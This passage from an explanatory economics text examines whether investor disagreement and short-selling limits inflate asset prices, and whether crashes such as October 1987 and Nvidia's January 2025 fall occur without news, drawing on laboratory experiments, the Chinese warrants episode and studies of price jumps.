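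Lasting disagreement of this kind creates a resale premium only if the identity of the most optimistic investor changes over time. The other half of the variation could include such changes, although some of it is only error in people's answers.

### A laboratory market with public news

In the opening example, disagreement can affect the price if Omar cannot sell short. In the table's third row, Ruth reads the report as $54 and Omar as $46. She wants to buy four shares from him, and the price stays at $50. If he owns only one share, he sells that one, and the price has to rise to $51.50 before Ruth is content to buy only one. The price rises even though their average reading is still $50, because Omar cannot sell as many shares as he wants to.

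Palfrey and Wang (2012), in *Speculative Overpricing in Asset Markets With Information Flows*, used a laboratory experiment to test a stronger claim, that disagreement can push a price above even the most optimistic trader's estimate. This can be tested in a laboratory because the experimenters know exactly what each piece of news should mean.

Palfrey and Wang (2012) published sample instructions for one version of their experiment in a supplement. In that version, a coin toss secretly decided whether every unit of an asset would pay 100 or 20 experimental dollars. Trading lasted 11 periods of 50 seconds each. After each period, a die roll determined a public announcement, which had a two-in-three chance of being "good news" if the payoff was high and a one-in-three chance if it was low. Each trader started with three units and a loan of 800 experimental dollars, and nobody could sell units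 they did not own.

The odds of a high payoff should therefore double with each good announcement and halve with each bad one:

| Good announcements minus bad | Chance of the high payoff | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| +2 | 0.80 | $84 |
| +1 | 0.67 | $73 |
| 0 | 0.50 | $60 |
| −1 | 0.33 | $47 |
| −2 | 0.20 | $36 |

In Palfrey and Wang's model, some traders can overreact to news and others underreact. The resale premium arises as it did when Ruth and Omar read one signal in two ways. If Ruth now counts every announcement twice and Omar ignores them all, either should pay $72 for a unit that both think is worth $60, as long as one announcement remains.

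In Palfrey and Wang's experiment, prices exceeded the most optimistic belief about the asset's value. Prices also responded differently to good and bad news, as the model predicts when one kind of trader sets the price after good news and another after bad news. Overpricing was smaller when the experimenters relaxed the limit on short selling. This is the most direct evidence that the limit matters, because they changed it themselves.

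Giving traders a lot of cash can also cause overpricing in a laboratory, and in these markets each trader had 800 dollars to spend on units worth an average of 180 in total. For *Bubbles and Financial Professionals*, Weitzel, Huber and colleagues ran 116 experimental markets with 412 finance professionals and 502 students. They found that even markets made up of professionals were prone to bubbles when traders started with a lot of cash or received more along the way. They also found that differing beliefs about prices drove the overpricing, but beliefs about what others will pay tomorrow are different from interpretations of news about what the asset is worth. Since the 1980s, experimenters have produced bubbles in markets where everyone knew the payoffs and had little to interpret.

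The instructions also told traders exactly how often good news would follow each coin toss. Anyone who drew the wrong conclusion had miscalculated, so the experiment fits Scheinkman and Xiong's overconfident investors better than Morris's reasonable people with different priors.

### Worthless warrants in China

Economists rarely know what an asset is worth outside the laboratory, but they did for a set of put warrants that traded in Shanghai and Shenzhen between 2005 and 2008. A put warrant gives its owner the right to sell a share to the company at a fixed price, called the strike price, near a fixed date. If the market price is far above the strike price when that date arrives, the right is worthless.

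Chinese share prices rose so much between 2005 and 2007 that most of these warrants had almost no chance of paying anything. Xiong and Yu (2009) studied 16 of them in *The Chinese Warrants Bubble*. On an average of 54 days per warrant, a standard option formula valued the warrant at less than half the smallest amount by which its price could move. On those days the warrants traded at an average price of 1 yuan, and each changed hands nearly three times a day. On the last day of trading, when buyers had at most four hours to resell, each warrant changed hands about once every 20 minutes.

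In case the formula was wrong, Xiong and Yu also calculated the most each warrant could be worth without using it. Chinese exchanges did not allow a share to fall by more than 10% in a day. Suppose a share costs 10 yuan, the strike price is 5 yuan and ten trading days remain. Even if the share falls 10% every day, it will end at 3.49 yuan, so the warrant cannot pay more than 1.51 yuan. Thirteen of the 16 warrants traded above this maximum at some point, for an average of six days. Two even traded above their strike price, which is the most a warrant could pay if the share became worthless.

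Xiong and Yu attribute the prices to the resale premium. Chinese law banned short selling, so anyone who knew the warrants were worthless could only stay away or buy in the hope of selling to someone who didn't. As the theory predicts, prices tended to fall as the end of trading approached and there were fewer chances to resell. They were also higher when trading was heavier and returns more volatile, and lower when more warrants were in circulation. Other explanations fit less well. The warrants were no use as insurance, because their returns had little to do with the returns on the shares, and they did not offer the rare large gains of a lottery ticket.

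Pearson, Yang and Zhang (2022) give a different explanation in *Feedback Trading and the Chinese Put Warrants Bubble*, based on individual trading records from a large securities firm. At midnight on 30 May 2007 the government tripled the tax on share trading, which did not apply to warrants. Share prices fell by about 6% that day, while the warrants rose by an average of 58% and their turnover increased twelvefold. People who had made money on warrants were more likely to buy them again, so the first jump in prices led to more buying, which raised prices further.

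Pearson and colleagues estimated how much buying came from this habit and added that estimate and the date of the tax change to Xiong and Yu's statistical analysis. With these additions, heavier trading and higher volatility were no longer associated with higher prices. They conclude that their results do not support the resale theory for these warrants, though it may still explain other bubbles.

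The trading records are an advantage because they show what individual buyers did after a gain. But the match between prices and estimated feedback buying is weaker evidence than it looks, because the estimate depends on owners' profits, and anything that raised prices would have given many owners a profit. Some buyers may also have had both motives, since someone who has just resold a warrant at a profit has good reason to think they can do it again.

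The episode shows that investors can keep an asset's price far above its value even when the information needed to work out that value is public. It is weaker evidence that differing interpretations of *news* raise prices, because the surge began with a tax that did not apply to the warrants, and the main disagreement was probably between people who understood the contract and people who did not. Xiong and Yu (2011), in a published paper also called *The Chinese Warrants Bubble*, stress the combined effect of differing beliefs and the ban on short selling. Feedback buying would also have faced much more selling if people who understood the warrants could have sold them short.

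### Internet shares

Internet shares rose by almost 1,000% between early 1998 and March 2000, then fell back to about where they had started. Economists Eli Ofek and Matthew Richardson argued in 2003 that disagreement and limits on short selling explain much of this. As Werner reports, they found that internet companies accounted for nearly 40% of all trading in American shares during the rise, about twice the proportion before 1997. An internet share traded three times as much as other shares. Shares in newly listed internet companies rose by an average of 89% on their first day of trading.

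Option prices indicate that internet shares were hard to sell short, even though investors had sold short twice as large a fraction of them as of other shares. By buying a call option (the right to buy at a fixed price), selling a put option with the same terms and lending out some cash, an investor can reproduce the returns on a share that pays no dividend. Suppose this package costs $95 while the share costs $100. Anyone who could sell the share short at no cost would sell it and buy the package, for an almost certain profit of $5. Gaps of this kind were unusually common among internet companies, so borrowing the shares must have been expensive or impossible for many people who wanted to sell them short.

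Ofek and Richardson attribute the disagreement to the large number of private investors. In March 2000, institutions owned 25% of the typical internet company and 40% of the typical non-internet company. But Werner also cites a later study by Griffin and colleagues, which found that institutions were the largest buyers while prices rose, with hedge funds the most aggressive. Private investors became the main buyers only after the peak. This pattern fits Abreu and Brunnermeier's professionals, who knowingly ride a bubble, at least as well as it fits a market dominated by naive enthusiasts.

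The fall coincided with a large increase in the number of tradable shares. Hong and colleagues note that typically 80% of a newly listed internet company's shares belonged to insiders and early investors who could not yet sell them, and many of these restrictions expired as prices fell. The timing supports their model, but many other things changed in 2000, and the sector's fall is only one event.

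Some economists doubt that there was a bubble in internet shares, because investors may have revised their views of the internet's prospects sensibly as they learned more. John Cochrane accepts that some of these shares were unusually expensive, but he thinks people paid extra because the shares were so easy to trade, just as people hold cash for its convenience although it pays no interest.

Suppose a share is likely to lose 20% over the next year as its price returns to normal. Someone who plans to hold it for a year should avoid it, but someone who plans to hold it for a week expects to lose only about 0.4%, and may accept that loss to bet on the week's news. This buyer doesn't need to expect to resell the share to someone more optimistic.

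Heavy trading and high prices go together under both accounts, so the fact that they did in 1999 cannot show which is right. The accounts also overlap. People want a share that is easy to trade mainly so they can act on opinions that others do not hold, so disagreement may also explain why they value that convenience. Cochrane's premium also depends on limited supply, since short sellers could otherwise provide more of the same convenient asset.

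### Does disagreement raise prices without a limit on short selling?

Pessimists faced limits on short selling in the laboratory, the warrants market and the internet boom. To find out whether disagreement alone can move prices, economists need to compare many companies that differ both in how much people disagree about them and in how easy their shares are to sell short.

Diether, Malloy and Scherbina (2002), in *Differences of Opinion and the Cross Section of Stock Returns*, sorted American companies by how far apart analysts' earnings forecasts were. If disagreement makes a share too expensive, its later returns should be poor. Shares in the fifth of companies with the most disagreement did return about 9.5% a year less than shares in the fifth with the least. This is hard to explain if disagreement is simply a sign of risk, because investors normally demand a higher return for taking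 risk.

Avramov, Chordia, Jostova and Philipov (2009), in *Dispersion in Analysts' Earnings Forecasts and Credit Rating*, later traced most of this finding to a small group of companies with the worst credit ratings, especially around the time those ratings fell. The poor returns may therefore arise partly because investors are slow to recognise that a company is in trouble, and that trouble would also make analysts disagree.

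In *Short-Sale Constraints, Differences of Opinion, and Overvaluation*, Boehme, Danielsen and Sorescu (2006) found that shares were systematically overpriced only when investors both disagreed about them and had difficulty selling them short. This agrees with the opening example, in which Ruth and Omar's disagreement changed the price only when Omar ran out of shares to sell. It also suggests that earlier tests found an effect of disagreement partly because the companies that people disagree about most are often small and hard to sell short.

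### Shares in artificial intelligence companies

In January 2026, Werner used the same ideas to judge whether shares in AI-related companies were in a speculative bubble. The massive investment in them suggested to him that optimists dominated the market and largely set the prices. But he found little evidence of widespread short selling or other bets against the shares. Without many pessimists in the market, he thought the case for a bubble was limited, though he considered the question still open.

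His conclusion applies only to overpricing that comes from a resale premium. If nearly everyone is too optimistic, prices can be much too high without any such premium, and they can fall a long way when everyone changes their mind.

A lack of short selling is also ambiguous evidence, since the views of pessimists who cannot sell short do not show up in trading. Among internet companies in 1999, short selling was both unusually common and unusually difficult. To tell whether there are pessimists who cannot sell short, researchers would need to know what it costs to borrow the shares, or ask investors what they think, as Giglio and colleagues did for the market as a whole.

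Even clear signs of disagreement do not mean a crash will follow. Shares in the car maker Tesla rose by 600% in 2020, amid well-publicised differences of opinion, heavy trading and heavy short selling. Werner thinks this had all the signs of a speculative bubble, but no major crash followed.

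## Do markets fall sharply without news?

Tesla's shares in 2020 showed that heavy disagreement need not end in a crash. Economists can also start from large falls and look for their causes. October 1987 is a natural first case because Hart and Tauman use it as their example of a crash that no bad news could justify.

### October 1987

The Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large American companies, lost 31% in four trading days. President Reagan appointed the Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms (1988), which gathered records of individual trades from the exchanges to work out who had sold and when.

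| Day | Change in the Dow | Main events |
|---|---|---|
| Wednesday 14 October | −95 points (−3.8%) | Poor trade figures and a bill to end tax breaks for takeovers |
| Thursday 15 October | −57 points (−2.4%) | Heavy selling at the opening and in the last half hour |
| Friday 16 October | −108 points (−4.6%) | Options on share indexes expire |
| Monday 19 October | −508 points (−22.6%) | Large funds sell all day, and many shares open late |
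| Tuesday 20 October | +102 points (+5.9%) | The Federal Reserve promises support, and companies offer to buy back shares |
| Wednesday 21 October | +186 points (+10.1%) | Interest rates continue to fall |

There was some bad news. On Wednesday morning the government announced a trade deficit of $15.7 billion for August, about $1.5 billion more than expected. Traders sold dollars and government bonds, and the yield on long-term bonds rose above 10% for the first time in two years, which made shares less attractive. The same day, members of a Congressional committee were filing a bill to remove tax benefits for corporate takeovers, and shares in likely takeover targets collapsed. The Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms called these two events triggers.

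The days before the 1987 crash were less calm than those in Hart and Tauman's model. In the model, Alice and Bob place the same orders every day until the last, so an observer sees nothing change. In 1987, prices fell for three days in a row, trading grew heavier, and on Friday the Dow had its largest one-day drop in points up to then. Hart and Tauman can still say that nothing in the news justified the crash's loss of about $1 trillion.

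#### Automatic selling

Investors had $60 to $90 billion of shares under portfolio insurance, the strategy of selling automatically as prices fall. These were only 2% to 3% of all American shares, which had been worth about $3.2 trillion, since a loss of $1 trillion was 31% of the market. But under a typical program, a fund sold more than 20% of its shares when the market fell by 10%. The market had fallen that far by Friday's close, so insurers needed to sell at least $12 billion of shares to follow their programs, but they had sold less than $4 billion. Over the weekend, one insurer told a client to sell 70% of its remaining shares on Monday.

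Other professionals could see these sales coming. According to the Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms, some sold first and planned to buy back at lower prices. Newspaper readers knew about the danger too. Carlson (2007), in *A Brief History of the 1987 Stock Market Crash*, cites a 12 October *Wall Street Journal* article in which critics warned that portfolio insurance could turn a decline into a rout. Readers could not have known how many orders would be waiting a week later.

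On Monday the insurers sold about $4 billion of index futures, which are contracts to buy or sell a basket of shares at a later date, and just under $2 billion of shares. That was about 15% of the $41 billion traded in the two markets. Estimates of their share of futures trading differ mostly because they use different totals. The task force's figure is over 40%, excluding the exchange's own market makers. *Stock Index Futures and Stock Market Activity in October 1987*, which uses data from the futures regulator, gives a range of 12% to 24% of all futures sales around the time of the crash. The insurers sold 34,500 of the 162,000 contracts traded on Monday, or 21%, which is consistent with both.

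Regulators drew different conclusions from such figures. Carlson reports that the Securities and Exchange Commission thought the insurers had also frightened off buyers, who could not tell how much more selling was to come. An inquiry by the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, where most of the futures traded, found that portfolio insurance was only one of many sources of selling. The acting head of the futures regulator said the trading records did not match the theory of a downward spiral between shares and futures.

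The insurers' fraction of trading doesn't measure how much they moved the price. Only about 3% of American shares changed hands during the four-day fall, but the rest lost value too. A fund that must sell at any price can lower prices much more than a trader who buys and sells equal amounts.

The trading system also failed under the load. On Monday the New York Stock Exchange reported trades more than an hour late. By the regulator's count, shares that made up 30% of the S&P 500 index had not begun trading half an hour after the opening. Investors could not tell what their shares were worth or whether their orders had gone through. Early in the afternoon, the head of the Securities and Exchange Commission mentioned a possible halt in trading. The remark started rumours that the exchange would close, and some traders sold for fear that they would be unable to sell later.

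#### What investors said they were thinking

The economist Robert Shiller sent questionnaires to investors within days of the crash. Carlson notes that many said they had reacted more to the fall in prices than to any particular news. Shiller (1987) reported in *Investor Behavior in the October 1987 Stock Market Crash* that no story or rumour from Monday or the weekend could account for what people did. Both buyers and sellers had generally thought beforehand that shares were overpriced. Shiller, Konya and Tsutsui later asked Japanese institutions similar questions, and the institutions said the fall in American prices had been foremost in their minds.

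These answers support one part of Hart and Tauman's account, because investors were watching each other rather than the news. But in the model, Bob sells because he infers that Alice knows something. Most of Shiller's respondents blamed the crash on other investors' psychology, which suggests that they did not think the sellers were better informed. They may have sold because they expected others to keep selling, which requires no belief about the companies.

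#### Did prices recover?

The Dow regained 57% of Monday's loss in two days, according to Federal Reserve History's *Stock Market Crash of 1987*. The index passed its earlier high less than two years later, and no recession followed. The two-day rebound looks like the recovery that economists expect after a temporary shortage of buyers.

The rebound after the October 1987 crash did not last. *What Moves Stock Prices?* (Cutler, Poterba and Summers, 1988) lists the largest daily changes in the S&P 500. On those figures, an index of 100 before the crash fell to 79.5 on Monday and recovered to 91.4 by Wednesday. It then fell 3.9% on Thursday and 8.3% the following Monday, to 80.5. Prices were only about 1% higher a week after the crash than at the close on the day of the crash, so a brief shortage of buyers cannot explain the whole fall.

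### Matching large moves to the news

Cutler and his colleagues wanted to know whether October 1987 was exceptional. They first took seven monthly economic series, such as dividends, industrial production and inflation, used past figures to predict the next one in each series, and treated the prediction error as news. This news explained only about a fifth of the variation in monthly share returns from 1926 to 1985. Methods that allowed for investors learning about the economy before the statistics came out raised the figure to about a third.

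They then chose 49 political and military events that had led the front page of the *New York Times* and that its business section had described as affecting the market. Share prices moved by an average of 1.46%, up or down, on those days, compared with 0.56% on all days from 1941 to 1987. Prices fell by 4.4% after the attack on Pearl Harbor and by 6.6% after President Eisenhower's heart attack, but hardly moved when the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan. The variance of returns on the days of these events was only about six times that on ordinary days, and such days are rare.

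Finally, Cutler and colleagues looked up how the *New York Times* had explained the 50 largest daily moves since 1946. A few had an obvious cause, such as the outbreak of the Korean War. For most, the newspaper's explanation did not seem important enough to account for the move, and for some it gave none. When prices fell by 6.7% on 3 September 1946, the newspaper reported "no basic reason for the assault on prices".

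The finance professor Bradford Cornell repeated the exercise for 1988 to 2012 (dates from the investment blog Novel Investor). CBS News' *What moves stock prices?* quotes his conclusion that large moves had become, if anything, harder to explain. For example, he could not see how the news on 13 October 2008 could have changed the value of all American shares by 5% to 10%.

*What Triggers Stock Market Jumps?* (Baker, Bloom and colleagues, 2021) reached a more reassuring result with far more data. It covered the 1,179 days between 1900 and 2023 on which American shares rose or fell by at least 2.5%. More than 45 trained readers read the next day's newspapers and sorted each journalist's explanation into one of 17 categories, such as monetary policy, company earnings or unknown. Overall, 17% of the jumps had no identifiable reason. That proportion fell from about 35% to 10% over the last 90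 years, perhaps because economic statistics and financial reporting improved.

The readers were fairly consistent. For jumps since 1980, two people reading about the same jump in the *Wall Street Journal* chose the same category 78% of the time. The categories also matched the Federal Reserve's schedule. Jumps that journalists attributed to monetary policy were much more common on the day of a scheduled meeting or the day after.

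Different newspapers agreed less often. On 26 December 2018 share prices rose by about 5%. The *New York Times* credited strong holiday shopping, the *Los Angeles Times* offered three explanations, and the *Wall Street Journal* reported that traders could not explain it. Baker and colleagues measured how clear the cause of each jump was by combining such disagreements with how confident the journalists seemed. Share prices were unusually volatile for at least two weeks before and after the jumps with unclear causes.

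### Jumps that build up inside the market

Joulin, Lefevre, Grunberg and the physicist Jean-Philippe Bouchaud (2008) studied individual companies' shares over much shorter periods. In *Stock Price Jumps*, they compared sudden price changes with the times at which news agencies sent out their stories. They found that neither company news nor market-wide news could explain how often jumps happened or how large they were, and that large trades were not responsible either. They suggested that most jumps happen when few orders are waiting in the market, so that an ordinary fluctuation in buying and selling can move the price a long way.

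They also found that the extra volatility after a jump fades more slowly when there was no news. It fades roughly in proportion to 1/√*t* after a jump without news and 1/*t* after a news jump, where *t* is the time since the jump. So after 16 minutes, the extra volatility is about a quarter of its one-minute level if there was no news, compared with about a sixteenth if there was.

In *Exogenous and Endogenous Price Jumps Belong to Different Dynamical Classes*, Marcaccioli, Bouchaud and Benzaquen (2022) matched news about 300 companies to five years of detailed order records. When news causes a jump, volatility rises abruptly. Before a jump without news, volatility grows faster and faster until the price jumps. The difference is regular enough to tell many of the two kinds of jump apart by the shape of their volatility alone.

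Aubrun, Morel, Benzaquen and Bouchaud refined this idea in *Riding Wavelets* (2024), which the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published in 2025. They broke down the price changes around each jump into fluctuations of different lengths and used an algorithm to find the features that best separated the jumps. The main feature was again whether volatility was higher before or after the jump. The others were whether the price had already been moving in the direction of the jump, and whether it moved back afterwards. Many jumps hit several companies' stocks within the same minute, and Aubrun and colleagues argue that a significant fraction of these simultaneous jumps spread from one stock to another without any common news.

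This is the best evidence that markets can produce sudden moves by themselves, but it does not favour Hart and Tauman's mechanism over others. Rising volatility before a jump suggests that traders are reacting to each other's visible behaviour, whereas in the nine-state example that behaviour stays the same until the crash. The rise in volatility is also only indirect evidence of a jump's cause. If news leaks to a few traders and others notice their buying or selling, volatility could build up in the same way before any agency reports the story.

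### Why the studies disagree

| Study | Moves examined | What counts as an explanation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cutler and colleagues | The 50 largest daily moves, 1946 to 1987 | News important enough to change what shares are worth | Most moves lack one |
| Baker and colleagues | 1,179 daily moves of at least 2.5%, 1900 to 2023 | A cause given in the next day's newspapers | 83% have one |
| Joulin and colleagues | Sudden changes in single companies' shares | A news agency story at about the same time | Most jumps lack one |

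Cutler's and Baker's groups disagree less than their results suggest, because they ask different questions. After the crash of 19 October 1987, the *New York Times* mentioned worries about the dollar and the trade deficit. A reader following Baker and colleagues' method could record those worries as the cause. Cutler and his colleagues would reply that such worries could not make American companies worth a fifth less than on the previous trading day. Baker and colleagues leave open whether the news justified the size of each move.

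It is hard to judge how large a move some news can justify. Suppose a share pays a dividend *D* that grows at a rate *g* for ever, and investors require a return *r*. The share is then worth

*D*/(*r* − *g*).

If investors require a 9% return and expect dividends to grow by 6% a year, a share is worth 33.3 times its dividend. If they lower their growth forecast to 5.1%, its value falls 23%, to 25.6 times its dividend. So a change of less than one percentage point in a long-term forecast can produce a fall like that of 1987. But this calculation doesn't explain why so many people would have changed their forecasts on the same Monday.

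The studies of single shares also include many smaller moves. A one-minute jump can stand out from a share's usual movements even if it is far below 2.5%. Baker and colleagues found that journalists had no explanation for 10% of market moves above 2.5%, 17% of those between 2% and 2.5%, and 43% of those on a sample of ordinary days. It is therefore not surprising that most small jumps have no story attached.

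Researchers may also fail to recognise relevant news. In *Which News Moves Stock Prices?*, Boudoukh, Feldman and colleagues used software to sort stories by type and tone. After separating the relevant stories from the rest, they found a much stronger connection between news and prices than earlier studies had.

Newspapers can cause the opposite error, because journalists know what the market did before they write. On most days there is both good and bad news, and a journalist can pick whichever fits. Editors also choose which moves to report. *Stock Market Performance in the Media (2026)* finds that, in coverage of the main German share index, larger moves get more attention than smaller ones, and falls get more than rises. A study that started from headlines would therefore overcount falls.

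### Does heavy trading come before lopsided falls?

Economists can also test some theories of crashes without finding the news behind each fall. In Hong and Stein's model, a limit on short selling hides pessimists' information, so large falls should be more common than large rises, especially after heavy trading. Chen, Hong and Stein (2001) tested this prediction in *Forecasting Crashes*.

They measured lopsidedness with skewness, which is the average cubed deviation of returns from their mean, divided by the cube of their standard deviation. Cubing keeps the sign of each deviation and gives the largest moves the most weight. Suppose a share rises by 1% on nine days and falls by 9% on the tenth. The average return is zero, the average cube is (9 × 1 − 729)/10 = −72, and the standard deviation is 3, so the skewness is −72/27, or about −2.7. Reversing the sign of every return would make the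 skewness about +2.7.

Chen and colleagues used data on individual American companies to predict the skewness of daily returns over the next six months. Skewness was most negative for companies whose shares had traded more heavily than usual in the previous six months, as the model predicts, and for those whose prices had risen over the previous three years, which also fits a bursting bubble. The pattern was similar for the market as a whole, but there were too few separate periods to be confident of it. This is a significant gap, because the model is meant to explain crashes in the whole market.

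Heavy trading is also an imperfect measure of disagreement, because people trade for many other reasons. Later researchers have therefore studied limits on short selling directly. Bris, Goetzmann and Zhu (2007) compared 46 countries in *Efficiency and the Bear*. Where investors could not or did not sell short, bad news reached prices more slowly, as Hong and Stein would expect. But market returns in those countries were less negatively skewed.

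An American experiment had a different result. From 2005 to 2007, the Securities and Exchange Commission lifted some restrictions on short selling for about a thousand companies, chosen largely arbitrarily. In *Short-Sale Constraints and Stock Price Crash Risk*, Deng, Gao and Kim (2020) found that these companies' shares became less likely to crash than others. This is stronger evidence than a comparison of countries, which differ in many other ways. However, Deng and colleagues explain the effect differently, arguing that short sellers make it harder for managers to hide bad news. The information that comes out in a crash may therefore have been hidden by a company's own managers rather than by pessimists who stayed out of the market.

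### What a missing headline can hide

Even a perfect record of the news could not rule out an outside cause for a fall, because traders may have learned something privately that no newspaper reported. Cutler and colleagues concede that nobody can refute this explanation, but they doubt it because news important enough to move the whole market should leave traces in later statistics or reports. Their reply is convincing for information about the economy but weaker for information about other traders, such as how many funds will have to sell on Monday, which may never appear in economic statistics.

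Investors can also respond late to news that is already public. Huberman and Regev (2001) describe a clear case in *Contagious Speculation and a Cure for Cancer*. On Sunday 3 May 1998, the *New York Times* ran a front-page story about a possible cancer treatment licensed to a small company, EntreMed. Its shares rose from about $12 at Friday's close to about $52 at Monday's. But the journal *Nature* had published the result more than five months earlier, and newspapers, including the *Times*, had reported it then.

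Researchers who looked only at Monday's newspapers would find a cause for EntreMed's rise, even though there was almost no new information about the company. Because the story was on the front page, every reader knew that many other people were reading it too. Old news can become common knowledge in this way, which gives traders who care about what others will do next a reason to respond.

#### Nvidia in January 2025

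Investors' response to the Chinese AI company DeepSeek raises the same difficulty on a much larger scale. DeepSeek released its R1 model on 20 January 2025, together with a technical paper. It had reported in December that the final training run of an earlier model cost less than $6 million. If good models could be trained that cheaply, AI companies might need fewer chips from Nvidia, which sells most of the chips used for training.

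Nvidia's shares rose over the next three trading days and fell by about 3% on Friday. Over the weekend, DeepSeek's app became the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store, and newspapers began to cover it widely. On Monday 27 January, Nvidia's shares fell by 17%. The company lost almost $600 billion in value, the largest one-day loss for any company up to then.

Journalists readily named the cause, so this fall would count as explained under Baker and colleagues' method. But the most important facts about the model had been public for a week. Investors may have needed that time to understand them, or they may have understood them earlier and sold only when the headlines convinced them that everyone else was about to sell.

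Investors also interpreted the facts differently. Some thought cheaper AI would reduce the demand for chips, while others thought people would use so much more of it that demand would rise. The shares rose almost 9% on Tuesday, recovering about two fifths of the loss. Buyers may have pushed the price back after an overreaction, or optimists may have needed a day to find the money. Prices alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right, but the case fits Hart and Tauman's model poorly because DeepSeek's release came from outside the market.

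### What would single out Hart and Tauman's mechanism?

A direct test of the Hart and Tauman model would need records of each trader's orders, not just prices. Regulators can collect such records, as the task force did in 1987. But a run of identical orders that suddenly ends would not be enough to confirm the model, because a fund may stop buying when its money runs out or its manager changes.

The test would also have to show that the buyers changed their minds because of what they saw the sellers do. Changes in exchange rules could help, such as the Paris stock exchange's decision in 2001 to stop showing which broker had placed each order. If traders had been learning from each other's orders in the way Hart and Tauman describe, they should have changed their minds later or less often once they could no longer tell who was selling. Traders may also have placed different orders because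 nobody could identify them, and researchers would have to allow for that.

An outside trigger is the hardest thing to rule out in a real market. In a laboratory, an experimenter can rule it out by design. Suppose the experimenter gives two players Alice's and Bob's information from the nine-state example, with state 1 as the true state. A computer fills every order at a fixed price of $70, so neither player has to worry about who is on the other side. The model makes a different prediction for each version of the experiment:

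| What Bob sees | When he should start to sell |
|---|---|
| Alice's order each day | Day 5 |
| Nothing about Alice's orders | Never |
| Alice's orders, after an announcement that the state is not 9 | Day 4 |
| Orders from a program that he knows will always sell | Never |

In the last version, Bob sees the same orders as in the first, but they contain no information about the company. If he starts to sell anyway, he is imitating the selling rather than learning from it.

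None of the studies discussed here tests the mechanism directly. The 1997 version of Hart and Tauman's paper contains no data, and its only real-market example is the crash of October 1987. The experiments on betting and on the messy-faces puzzle test parts of the reasoning that Alice and Bob need, but they don't test whether a buyer who sees the same orders day after day will suddenly begin to sell.
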